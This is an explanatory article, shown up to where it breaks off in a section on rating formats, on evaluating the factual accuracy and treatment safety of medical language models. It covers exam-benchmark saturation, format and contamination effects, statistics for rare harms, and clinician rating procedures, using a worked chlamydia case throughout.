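# How to judge the factual accuracy and treatment safety of medical language models

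## What exam scores measure and what a free-text answer adds

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which also lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors use these models to check a dose or think through a difficult case, and patients use them to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Some models are general-purpose, and others, like Google's MedGemma, have had extra training on medical material. Here, "medical language model" means any of these models when it is used to answer a medical question.

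Evaluating a medical language model requires checking separately whether the medical statements in its answers are true and whether a patient could be harmed by someone acting on those answers, or by what they leave out. For years, researchers mostly measured neither directly. Instead, they counted how many questions from doctors' licensing exams the models answered correctly. The best models now get nearly all of them right, which is impressive but is weaker evidence about their written advice than one might think.

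### How a MedQA question works

The best-known exam set is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected its 61,097 questions from real and mock board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A "MedQA score" usually means the score on the 1,273 American test questions. Some of these test a single fact, while others describe a patient at length and require the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. The team randomly deleted one wrong option from each American question, leaving four options, one of them correct, so blind guessing scores about 25%.

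The score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model picked the right option. There is no partial credit, and all mistakes count equally, so choosing a drug that would kill the patient lowers the score as much as forgetting which enzyme a vitamin assists.

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tested scored 36.7% on the American questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, report later scores of 60.2% for OpenAI's Codex in 2022 and 86.1% for GPT-4 in 2023. In their own runs in September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 94.7%. They use 87% as the reference score for human experts, and the pass mark is 60%.

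Scores this high no longer separate models. Four of the fourteen models in the September runs scored between 94.0% and 94.7%, a spread of nine questions. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.6 percentage points for 94.7% on 1,273 questions. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 1.2 points either way, more than the whole spread. More than half of the questions (668) contribute nothing to a ranking, because all twelve models in the main comparison answered them correctly, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

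Some of the remaining questions may have bad answer keys. Across the four exam sets in the study, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. No clinician has adjudicated those cases, so the count is only a reason for suspicion. But the leading models differ by less than one point, so even a few faulty keys could affect their ranking. Scores are also near the ceiling on other licensing exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports 95.6% to 97.2% for four models of the GPT-5 generation on 793 Japanese questions, with no significant difference between any two.

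### One patient, with and without the options

One MedQA item describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but on a recent trip he had unprotected sex with someone else. He has type 1 diabetes and wears an insulin pump. His urine contains white blood cells, but a routine culture grows nothing. The test-taker must choose the most likely cause from four options. The correct one is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and the others are lupus, tuberculosis, and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

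A test-taker can reach the answer by elimination. Lupus and tuberculosis are unlikely explanations for three days of burning in a healthy young man, and early syphilis typically causes a painless sore. The options leave out gonorrhoea, so the test-taker doesn't have to rule it out. Yet gonorrhoea would fit this case fairly well, since a routine urine culture often fails to grow it, and it needs a different antibiotic.

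If the man instead types his story into a chatbot and asks what he should do, the model needs skills that picking option A barely tests. It has to suggest chlamydia unprompted and include gonorrhoea as a possibility. It has to recommend a urine test for both infections, probably an antibiotic, blood tests for HIV and syphilis, no sex until treatment is over, and treatment for his partners. It should leave out a scan or a tuberculosis work-up, which would bring him cost and worry for almost no benefit. It should also identify missing information, such as drug allergies, and take account of the date of the encounter, because an HIV test in the first weeks after exposure can miss an infection and needs repeating.

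His case also illustrates the basic terms of evaluation. A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that can be checked on its own, such as that a week of doxycycline is the standard treatment for chlamydia. *Factual accuracy* means that the medical claims in an answer are true according to current medical knowledge. The doxycycline claim is accurate. The claim that a single dose of azithromycin is an equally good first choice matched American guidance until 2021 but no longer does, so whether an answer is accurate depends on when it is judged.

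*Faithfulness* means that a given source, such as the patient's record or a cited paper, supports the statement. If the model writes that the man's gonorrhoea test came back negative, the statement is unfaithful because his record contains no such test, though it might turn out to be true. If the model cites a guideline from 2015 for the azithromycin claim, the claim is faithful to that source but out of date.

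A medical action is *appropriate* when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm for the particular patient. Doxycycline is appropriate for this man, but if his girlfriend is pregnant and infected, doctors would normally give her azithromycin instead. The right recommendation depends on the patient, even though the facts about the two drugs are the same.

An *error of commission* is recommending something the patient should not have. For example, the model might mistake the white cells for a sign of a bladder infection and recommend ciprofloxacin, which does not reliably cure chlamydia. Drugs in its class can also dangerously raise or lower blood sugar in people who take insulin. An *error of omission* is failing to recommend something the patient needs. An answer with the right diagnosis, drug and dose that never mentions his girlfriend leaves her at risk of lasting damage to her fertility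 and him likely to catch the infection again from her. Every sentence in that answer could be true, so a check of its facts alone would miss the omission.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if someone followed the advice, and raters usually grade it mild, moderate or severe. A needless repeat of the urine culture would be mild. A steep drop in blood sugar would be severe, even though most people who take ciprofloxacin never have one, because severity is separate from likelihood. A rating scale that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

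### How far raters agree

A grader can look up the standard drug for chlamydia but has to judge whether leaving out the girlfriend is a moderate or a severe omission, and two competent doctors may grade it differently. Evaluations that rely on such judgements therefore report *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which independent raters give the same marks.

For categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. It corrects the raw agreement between two raters for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

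κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the raters agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned marks at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two doctors mark 100 answers as safe or harmful. They agree that 85 are safe and 5 are harmful, and each flags 5 answers that the other passes. Raw agreement is 90%. Each doctor calls 90% of the answers safe, so chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The doctors agree on only a third of the answers that at least one of them thought harmful. Harmful answers are usually rare, so raw agreement on safety can be high even when doctors often disagree about which answers are harmful. For ordered grades such as mild, moderate and severe, weighted kappa penalises a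 gap of two grades more than a gap of one.

For numerical ratings, say a quality score from 1 to 5, studies often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the total variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + residual variance)

"Variance between raters" reflects differences in how strict raters are, and the residual is everything else, including inconsistency. This version measures absolute agreement. A "consistency" version drops the rater term from the denominator, so a harsh rater and a lenient one count as agreeing if they rank the answers identically.

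Researchers may also report the ICC for the average of k raters, which divides the rater and residual variances by k. If the variance is 0.5 between answers, 0.1 between raters and 0.4 residual, the ICC is 0.5 for a single rater and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 0.8 for the mean of four. The second figure is higher only because it averages more raters, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless the study states which kind it is.

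### What happens to the score when the format changes

CRAFT-MD is the classic demonstration that exam scores do not carry over to diagnosis by conversation. In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues took 2,000 case descriptions, 1,800 of them from MedQA, and had one language model play the patient in lay terms. The model being tested asked questions until it offered a diagnosis, and another model judged whether the diagnosis was correct. Medical experts reviewed a subset of the conversations. The team also gave the models the same cases as written vignettes, with and without answer options.

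| Accuracy (%) | Vignette, with options | Conversation, with options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

These models are several generations old and the figures are out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates causes of error that an exam score combines. When Johri and colleagues condensed each GPT-4 conversation into a paragraph and gave it back to the model with the answer options, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.9%. So a little of the loss came from the facts being scattered over many turns. Most of the remaining gap to 82.0% presumably reflects facts that never came up in the conversation.

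Nananukul and Kejriwal repeated the test of answer options on twelve current models, giving each the same 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other exam sets, once with the options and once without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%. The two MedGemma models, the only medically specialised ones in the comparison, had the largest losses (40.0 and 37.6 points). The gap between large and small models widened from 10.1 points to 13.4. A hospital that uses exam scores to choose a small model for its own computers will therefore overestimate how close that model is to frontier models.

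Not all 31 points reflect missing knowledge, though, because many exam questions no longer have a single right answer once the options are removed. Another MedQA item describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the motor nerves, and the test-taker must choose what is most likely associated with its cause. The right option is a mutation in the gene *SOD1*. Without the options, a model could reasonably name *C9orf72*, a more common genetic cause in people of European descent, and a grader with only the answer key would mark it wrong.

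CareQA, which has a closed and an open version, shows how common this is. In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) started with 5,621 multiple-choice questions from Spanish exams for specialist healthcare training. They dropped questions about which option was false or the odd one out and had a language model rephrase the rest as open questions, which left 3,730. Human reviewers then objected that many of these had other valid answers, and the team removed another 961. All three reviewers accepted only 73.6% of a sample from the final 2,769. Nananukul and Kejriwal applied no such filter, so some of their 31 points must be due to the questions themselves.

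A *model judge*, a language model that grades another model's answers (here Claude Sonnet 5), compared each free-text answer with the key. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49, but saw each verdict and the reason for it before giving an opinion. That is a weaker test than two independent ratings, so I trust the direction of the drop, which is large and holds for all twelve models, more than its exact size.

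Arias-Duart and colleagues also compared closed, exam-style tests with open, free-text tests across up to twelve openly available models. Scores on the two kinds of test correlated very weakly. Among the open tasks, only scores for writing clinical notes rose with exam accuracy, and not by much. The correlations may be weak partly because most of the open-ended scores measure how closely the wording resembles a reference text. The finding therefore shows that exam scores cannot be used to predict these open-ended scores, but not that medical knowledge is irrelevant to good answers.

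### Altering the exam items

Other experiments keep the multiple-choice format but change the options. In one from 2025, described in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, Suhana Bedi's team replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert kept the 68 questions where that was now the only correct choice. The six models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, according to PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?*, so these results also come from older models. Bedi told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that the idea grew out of the team's earlier suite of 35 medical benchmarks, MedHELM, where most models had trouble with clinical decision support.

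Newer models still have this weakness, at least in part. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also includes items with no correct option and reports a substantial drop in accuracy on them. The one exception was Med-Phi, which improved in Polish but not in English.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options of several related questions into one list, deleted some of the right answers, and told the models that they could answer "none". On a set of medical questions with images, nine openly available vision models still chose an option for 96–100% of the questions that no longer had a right answer. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so for 54%. The models had to answer with little or no intermediate reasoning, which probably raised these rates. On a reading-comprehension set, printing "none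 of these" among the options made every model answer fewer of the unanswerable questions, but it also made most of them decline more of the answerable ones.

These tests measure whether a model notices that none of the options it is given is correct. If the man with the insulin pump asked, "Which of these two antibiotics from my cupboard should I take?", the model would have to answer "neither". An ordinary exam cannot test this because one of its options is always correct.

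A model may also score well because it is familiar with the questions. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered image-based medical questions without seeing the images and still got 37.7% right. When the experimenters replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, accuracy fell to 20%, about what guessing among five options would give. The right answer was still on the list, so GPT-5 had evidently been relying on the original wrong options to identify it.

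Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models had memorised exam questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The best model reconstructed about one in four. Models answered the questions they could reconstruct more accurately than the others, by 7.4 points when given the options and 14.5 points without them, though easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Accuracy on the questions they could not reconstruct was still 81.0% with the options, so memory explains only a small part of the exam scores.

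### Strong diagnosis and safe treatment

None of this shows that current systems diagnose poorly. In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next test. It was tested on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which it had to work through step by step. It diagnosed 83% of them correctly, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean press report. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without. On emergency-department cases, the system got 80% right and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists would handle cases as hard as the journal's, so the system's advantage over actual practice is probably smaller. Its accuracy is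 still far higher than GPT-4's 26.4% in conversation, although the two sets of cases are not comparable.

A high diagnostic score does not show that a model's treatment advice is safe. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes; a study with real patients in a Boston hospital is just starting. The score also covers only the diagnosis, not which drug to give, at what dose, or what else the patient needs. The simulation did count the estimated cost of tests, but that doesn't measure their risk to the patient. On NOHARM, a benchmark that counts harmful recommendations and omissions, models' results correlate only moderately with their exam scores. Two systems could both tell the man with the insulin pump that he has chlamydia and earn the same diagnostic score, while only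 one asks about his allergies and tells him to get his girlfriend treated.

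## Setting the question and choosing the cases

Evaluators have to decide who will use the model, and for what, before they can choose cases or grade answers, because the same omission can be more dangerous in one setting than in another. The man with the insulin pump might describe his symptoms to a chatbot at home, or a nurse in a sexual-health clinic might enter them and read the reply before acting. If the reply doesn't mention drug allergies, the nurse will probably ask about them anyway, but the man may not know that they matter.

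### Users, comparators and failure

McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise evaluators to write the objective and outcome measures into a protocol beforehand. A protocol from Rwanda, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, has an unusually clear question. The researchers compare decisions about whether to refer a patient, made by community health workers (the intended users) and by the model, with a clinical reference standard. To plan the sample, they assumed that the workers would be right 73.3% of the time, as general practitioners were in an earlier test where five models scored between 79.7% and 92.0%. Community health workers have less training than general practitioners, so the real gap between the workers and the models may be wider and easier to detect.

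The choice of comparator can change the conclusion. In *Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, a model identified the correct main diagnosis in 95.7% of 23 radiology reports, compared with 86.5% for individual human readers. But when the researchers pooled the readers' answers into a consensus, the model and the consensus differed on only two reports and each was right once, so the model did no better than the group. For a patient at home, the realistic comparator may be a web search or a week's wait for an appointment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, because inaction can also harm.

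The protocol should define failure in countable terms, such as more than one severe error per 100 consultations, and state whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the upper end of its confidence interval. *IatroBench* (2026) registered a limit of 0.5 on the average score for harm from commission and required the upper end of the 95% interval to stay within it. DeepSeek's average was 0.48, but its interval ran from 0.37 to 0.58, so it failed. Because small tests give wide intervals, this rule prevents a model from passing merely because the test was small.

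### Where the cases come from

No source of cases is good on every count.

| Source | Realism | Missing context | Privacy | Risk that the model saw it in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam vignettes | Low: tidy, and nearly every detail matters | Little | No real patient | High |
| Published case reports | Real but unusual patients, described with hindsight | Little | Journals usually require consent | High for old reports, lower for new ones |
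| Real consultations | High | Often a lot, including what the doctor saw but never wrote down | Serious | Low while the records stay private |
| Clinicians' chats with a model | High for that use | Shorthand, and often no access to the chart | Serious if clinicians paste in patient details | Low until release |
| Patients' questions | High for public chatbots | A lot, some of it crucial | Varies; even public posts can identify people | High for old forum posts |

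NOHARM draws on written consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. Details such as exact ages and laboratory values were changed to protect patients. These changes need a clinical check, because a different kidney result can mean a different dose. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 conversations between clinicians and a model, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

Missing context can be part of what the test should measure or a flaw in the case. If the patient never mentions allergies, a good response includes a question about them. But if the evaluators deleted the allergy list from the patient's record to save space, the model lacks information that would have been available in the clinic. Evaluators need to decide in advance whether a request for more information counts as a good answer, and whether they will then supply it.

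For cases from real practice, McKinney and colleagues suggest consecutive selection, which means taking every eligible patient in order of arrival. Otherwise evaluators tend to pick clear, well-documented cases and leave out the ambiguous ones that make up much of ordinary medicine.

### Cases the model has already seen

*Contamination* means that test cases or their answers were part of the model's training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so outsiders usually can't check directly. One defence is to use cases newer than the model.

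*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities where verified physicians answer questions. The version in the paper has 2,756 cases in English and Chinese, all posted since January 2023. Language models turn each discussion into a patient story, a question and the physician's advice. They discard the case if the story contains half or less of the information needed for an answer, if retrieved medical evidence contradicts any of the advice, or if the rewritten version adds anything that was not in the original discussion. The remaining cases are therefore more complete and more consistent with medical evidence than the forum discussions as a whole.

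Yan and colleagues tested 38 models, and 32 scored lower on cases posted after the model's training cutoff (or after its release, where the cutoff was unknown) than on the whole set. The largest drop was 3.99%. Contamination could explain the lower scores, but so could outdated knowledge, since a guideline from 2025 cannot be in the training data of a model trained in 2024. The newer cases may also be harder.

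To separate these explanations, the team tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without retrieved medical literature. Qwen3-14B scored 15.5% on the full set, 8.7% on the new cases, and 15.5% on the new cases with the literature. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, 36.8% and 37.2%, respectively. Qwen's recovery suggests that missing knowledge matters but doesn't prove it, because the literature might have raised scores on the old cases too. The paper's original title called the benchmark "contamination-free", but the published version uses the more accurate "contamination-limited".

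Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea in *LiveClin* to recent peer-reviewed case reports, which they renew twice a year. Their set has 1,407 reports, and the best of 26 models reached a case accuracy of only 35.7%. Recent cases become dated, so a score on either benchmark should be reported with the date of its cases.

The other defence is to keep some cases private. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. They then deliberately gave two models the published answers, one in its prompt and the other through training. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models under evaluation had such a gap, which is good evidence that they had not memorised the public cases.

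### Keeping later events out of the case

A case should contain only what the user could have known when the decision was due. McKinney and colleagues call a breach of this rule *temporal leakage*. In their example, a model has to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but the record already lists the antibiotics, so the model can infer what the doctor suspected.

In the record of the man with the insulin pump, "doxycycline started" would reveal the diagnosis, and so would a clinic letter headed "partner notification". Cutting the record off at a fixed time removes most such clues. A clinician should still read the final text, because a blood test result that arrived after the cutoff can remain if it is filed under the time the sample was taken. Case reports can reveal the diagnosis more subtly, because their authors already know it and tend to mention the travel history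 or the rash that turned out to matter.

### Fixing the model and the prompt

A product name can cover several versions of a model, so evaluators should lock one version where they can and otherwise record the dates of use. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that "gpt-4o" could refer to any of three dated versions, and that a chatbot's owner could switch between them without notice. Results also go out of date quickly. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) tested models from July and August 2024, and OpenAI had made two major releases by the time it was published.

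Park and colleagues describe a radiology study in which changing one word of the prompt, from "Calculate the LI-RADS category" to "Determine the LI-RADS category", substantially altered the answers. (LI-RADS grades how likely a liver lesion is to be cancer.) Evaluators should also develop the prompt on separate cases and then leave it unchanged, since someone who has read the test cases may write a prompt that suits those cases, even without meaning to.

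Each case should also start in a new session, because earlier cases in a chat window can influence later answers. Separate calls through a programming interface (API) carry nothing over, but patients use the app, which has hidden instructions and sometimes a memory of past conversations. Wu and colleagues entered about a tenth of their tasks by hand into clinical AI products, and wherever they also had API scores, the products scored lower. The tests were run on different dates, so the interface may not be the only cause. Still, a test of an app's safety should run at least some cases through the app.

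### Running each case more than once

The same model can answer the same prompt differently because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but a test at temperature zero is weak evidence of how a product will perform at a higher setting.

The average error rate over repeated runs is a better estimate of risk than a majority vote, because a real patient gets only one answer. Suppose a model recommends ciprofloxacin to the man with the insulin pump in 10% of runs. A single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and five runs have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of revealing it at least once. If evaluators take a majority vote over the five, the dangerous answer wins less than 1% of the time. Some accuracy studies count a case as correct when any attempt succeeds, which underestimates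 the risk even more.

### What the reporting checklists require

TRIPOD-LLM is one of two checklists that set out what a published evaluation should disclose. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) present it in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. Its 19 main items and 50 subitems cover the whole paper, from title to discussion. It requires evaluations to report the intended users and their place in the care pathway, the dates of the oldest and newest text in the data, the model version, the generation settings and how the researchers designed the prompts. They must also report the comparators, the assessors' qualifications and how closely the assessors agreed. Researchers studying a closed model must give the date on which they ran it.

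MI-CLEAR-LLM, the checklist by Park and colleagues, is narrower and more practical. Its eight categories include how researchers accessed the model (app, API or their own computers), the full text of representative prompts in a form readers can copy and run, and whether they entered each question separately. Researchers must also state the number of attempts per question, how they combined the answers, and any overlap between test data and training data. They should give the exact web address of any case taken from the internet.

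Compliance is poor. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues checked 246 radiology papers against both lists and found the reporting insufficient. None of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reported its prompts in full. Even perfect compliance would not make a test good, because a study with twenty easy cases and one run of each could satisfy every item. Gallifant and colleagues say that their list is not a tool for appraising quality.

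### How many cases a rare harm needs

Suppose a model makes no severe error on n independent cases. If its true rate of severe errors were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is known as the rule of three. With 100 clean cases, the true rate could still be about 3%, and with 300, about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that exactly 299 clean trials are needed to rule out a 1% rate. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. These limits are one-sided, so software that prints a two-sided 95% interval will give a higher upper end, 3.6% for 100 clean cases.

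When errors do occur, the usual choice is the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses. For 5 severe errors in 100 cases, the interval runs from 1.6%, the rate at which 5 or more errors would have a 2.5% chance, to 11.3%, the rate at which 5 or fewer would have that chance. The true rate could therefore be one in 60 or one in 9. With 15 errors in 300 cases, the same observed rate, the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%.

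Planning for only the minimum of 300 cases is risky, because a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing them without an error. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model's error rate is below 1%, evaluators need about 2,000 cases and a rule that allows a few errors.

Many studies choose their sample size to compare average quality scores, which takes far fewer cases than measuring how often severe errors occur. *Comparative performance of four large language models in generating evidence-based exercise prescriptions* used 30 patient profiles, more than the 24 its calculation required. That may be enough for its purpose, but if none of 30 answers contained a severe error, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Comparing two advisers on the same patients takes fewer patients than comparing them on different ones, but still takes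 many. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* estimated that future studies would need 150 patients to detect a difference in ratings of potential hazard and 240 to detect an improvement in the recommendations.

### Why more ratings are not more cases

All these calculations assume independent cases. NOHARM has 12,747 expert ratings, but they cover only 100 basic cases. Having three doctors rate the same option makes that rating more reliable, but it doesn't show how the model would treat another patient. Each case also has ten variants with irrelevant details changed, for 1,100 tasks in all. These variants aren't independent, because a model that misses a drug interaction in the original case will probably miss it in most of them.

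The intraclass correlation ρ, here the share of variation in the results that lies between cases, measures this overlap. With m versions of each case, N tasks are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Wu and colleagues report values of ρ between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions per case, the 1,100 tasks are therefore worth somewhere between 116 and 183 independent cases.

Repeated runs create the same problem. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* asked 50 questions three times each and counted 150 observations per model, more than the 108 required. If the three answers nearly always agreed, the effective sample was closer to 50. The main conclusions held in a later analysis that accounted for the repetition, because the differences between models were very large. Differences in rates of rare harm are seldom that large, so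 counting repeated answers as separate observations could change a study's conclusions about them.

The remedy is to resample whole cases, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Wu and colleagues draw cases at random with replacement, keep all versions of each drawn case together, recalculate the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of these scores gives the confidence interval. The method fails when there are no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. The rule of three, with the number of cases as n, is then safer.

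### Hard cases and ordinary use

Evaluators often fill a test with difficult cases because easy ones produce few errors to study. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), for example, deliberately includes difficult cases. This is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but the error rate depends on the mix of easy and difficult cases.

Suppose a model makes a severe error in 10% of hard cases and 0.5% of easy ones. Its severe error rate would be 5.25% on a test where half the cases are hard, but just under 1% in ordinary use if only 5% of the questions there are hard. Evaluators can reweight the results if they know how common hard and easy cases are in ordinary use, but most benchmarks don't record this. A test made up of hard but well-written questions from doctors may also understate the risk for patients who don't mention their insulin pump. Wu and colleagues therefore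 warn against reading their harm rates as rates of events in real care. Estimating those rates requires a consecutive or random sample of questions from the intended users.

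## Having clinicians rate the answers

The most direct way to find errors in a model's answers is to have doctors read them. A doctor can notice a dangerous drug or a missing question about allergies without a reference answer to compare with. But doctors get tired, prefer some writing styles to others and often disagree about harm, so the rating procedure has to limit how much these problems affect the score.

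### Preparing the raters and the scale

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people rated a model's medical answers, and used them to develop a procedure called QUEST. QUEST covers five groups of qualities: how good the information is (Q), how well the model understands and reasons (U), how it expresses itself (E), whether the answer is safe (S) and how far users trust it (T). The groups contain 17 dimensions, such as accuracy, comprehensiveness, empathy and bias, and evaluators pick the ones that matter for the intended use. Many studies leave out safety. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, a blinded study of questions about weight-loss surgery, scored accuracy and considered harm only indirectly, through correctness, so an accurate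 answer with a dangerous omission could have scored well.

For clinical uses, Tam and colleagues recommend six raters and at least 130 answers. The figure of 130 is the 75th percentile of the sample sizes in earlier studies, so it may not be enough to find a rare harm. Following the recommendation would still be an improvement, because the median study of clinical decision support used two raters.

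The raters' specialties matter too. For *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), Hosseini, Sin and colleagues asked three doctors specialising in radiology and pathology to compare answers to questions the public had typed into a medical chatbot. Such doctors will catch gross errors, but someone who works in a sexual-health clinic would be a better judge of the advice to the man with the insulin pump.

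The scale should describe what each score means. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) offers such descriptions, though nobody has yet tested how consistently doctors apply them. On its accuracy scale, a 1 means that the answer contains a false statement that could directly harm the patient, such as a wrong dose, and a 3 means that it contains minor inaccuracies that would not mislead anyone. Rating accuracy and harm together is convenient, but it makes it hard to tell later which of the two lowered a score.

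Their other proposal is more useful for safety. Before anyone reads the answers, the case authors list the errors that would be critical for that patient. For the man with the insulin pump, the list might include recommending ciprofloxacin and failing to mention his girlfriend's treatment. An answer with one of these errors gets a separate flag, which good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. Raters who can't judge may also choose "indeterminate" instead of guessing.

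Raters then need practice. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, gave doctors a short online course and let them start only after they had correctly answered a questionnaire on it. Hosseini and colleagues ran a trial round and kept its questions out of the main study. They also talked to the doctors beforehand and learned that a five-level scale of question difficulty was too fine to use, so they cut it to three levels.

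Blinding means hiding from raters who or what wrote each answer. Of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 reported that their raters were blinded, and 80 gave no information about it. Removing the model's name may not be enough. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) also deleted the chatbots' stock opening and closing phrases and their reference lists, but they warn that experts might still have recognised some chatbots by their tables or wordiness. Deleting references also prevents raters from seeing the sources that a real user could check.

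Each doctor should rate the answers alone before anyone compares the ratings and settles the differences, a step called adjudication. In QUEST, the raters discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines, retrain and rate again until their agreement reaches a target, such as a kappa of 0.7. If they rate the same answers again, some of the new agreement will come from remembering the discussion. Jiang and colleagues therefore advise freezing the revised scale and measuring agreement on answers nobody has scored.

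### Four ways to record a judgement

Suppose a chatbot tells the man that he probably has chlamydia and recommends doxycycline at the right dose. It also says that a single dose of azithromycin would work just as well, which is out of date, and it never mentions his girlfriend. The rating format affects what evaluators learn from having a doctor read this answer.

| Format | What the doctor might record | What the format can miss |
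|---|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 5 | 4 for accuracy | Which statement was wrong, and how much it matters |
| Yes/no criteria | "No" for "says that his partner needs treatment" | Anything without a criterion, here perhaps the azithromycin claim |
| Side-by-side preference | A win over an answer with the wrong drug | That the winning answer is also unsafe |
| Sentence-by-sentence marking | An error in the azithromycin sentence | The girlfriend, unless the doctor also has a list of what the answer should contain |

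**Overall scores** are quick and allow comparisons across many qualities, but they hide individual errors. The RAND/UCLA scale, for example, rates how appropriate a treatment is from 1 to 9. Gandini and colleagues had five experts score five chatbots' answers to ten questions about bone stress injuries, such as stress fractures. Every chatbot had a median accuracy score of 4, and neither accuracy nor harm differed significantly between them. With only ten questions, this is weak evidence that the chatbots are equally safe. A median would also look the same if one answer in ten were dangerous.

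The experts agreed much more on accuracy than on harm. Gwet's AC2, an alternative to kappa, was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.29 for harm. AC2 stays high when nearly all marks fall close together, as the accuracy marks did, so an AC2 of 0.84 is less impressive than a kappa of 0.84. Harm may have been harder to rate because the scale ran from "very poor" to "excellent", and raters had to remember that "excellent" meant no harm.

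**Yes/no criteria** are narrower, so evaluators can trace a low score to a particular failure. They work well for omissions that their writers anticipated, but are of little use for unexpected errors unless raters can also report problems outside the list.

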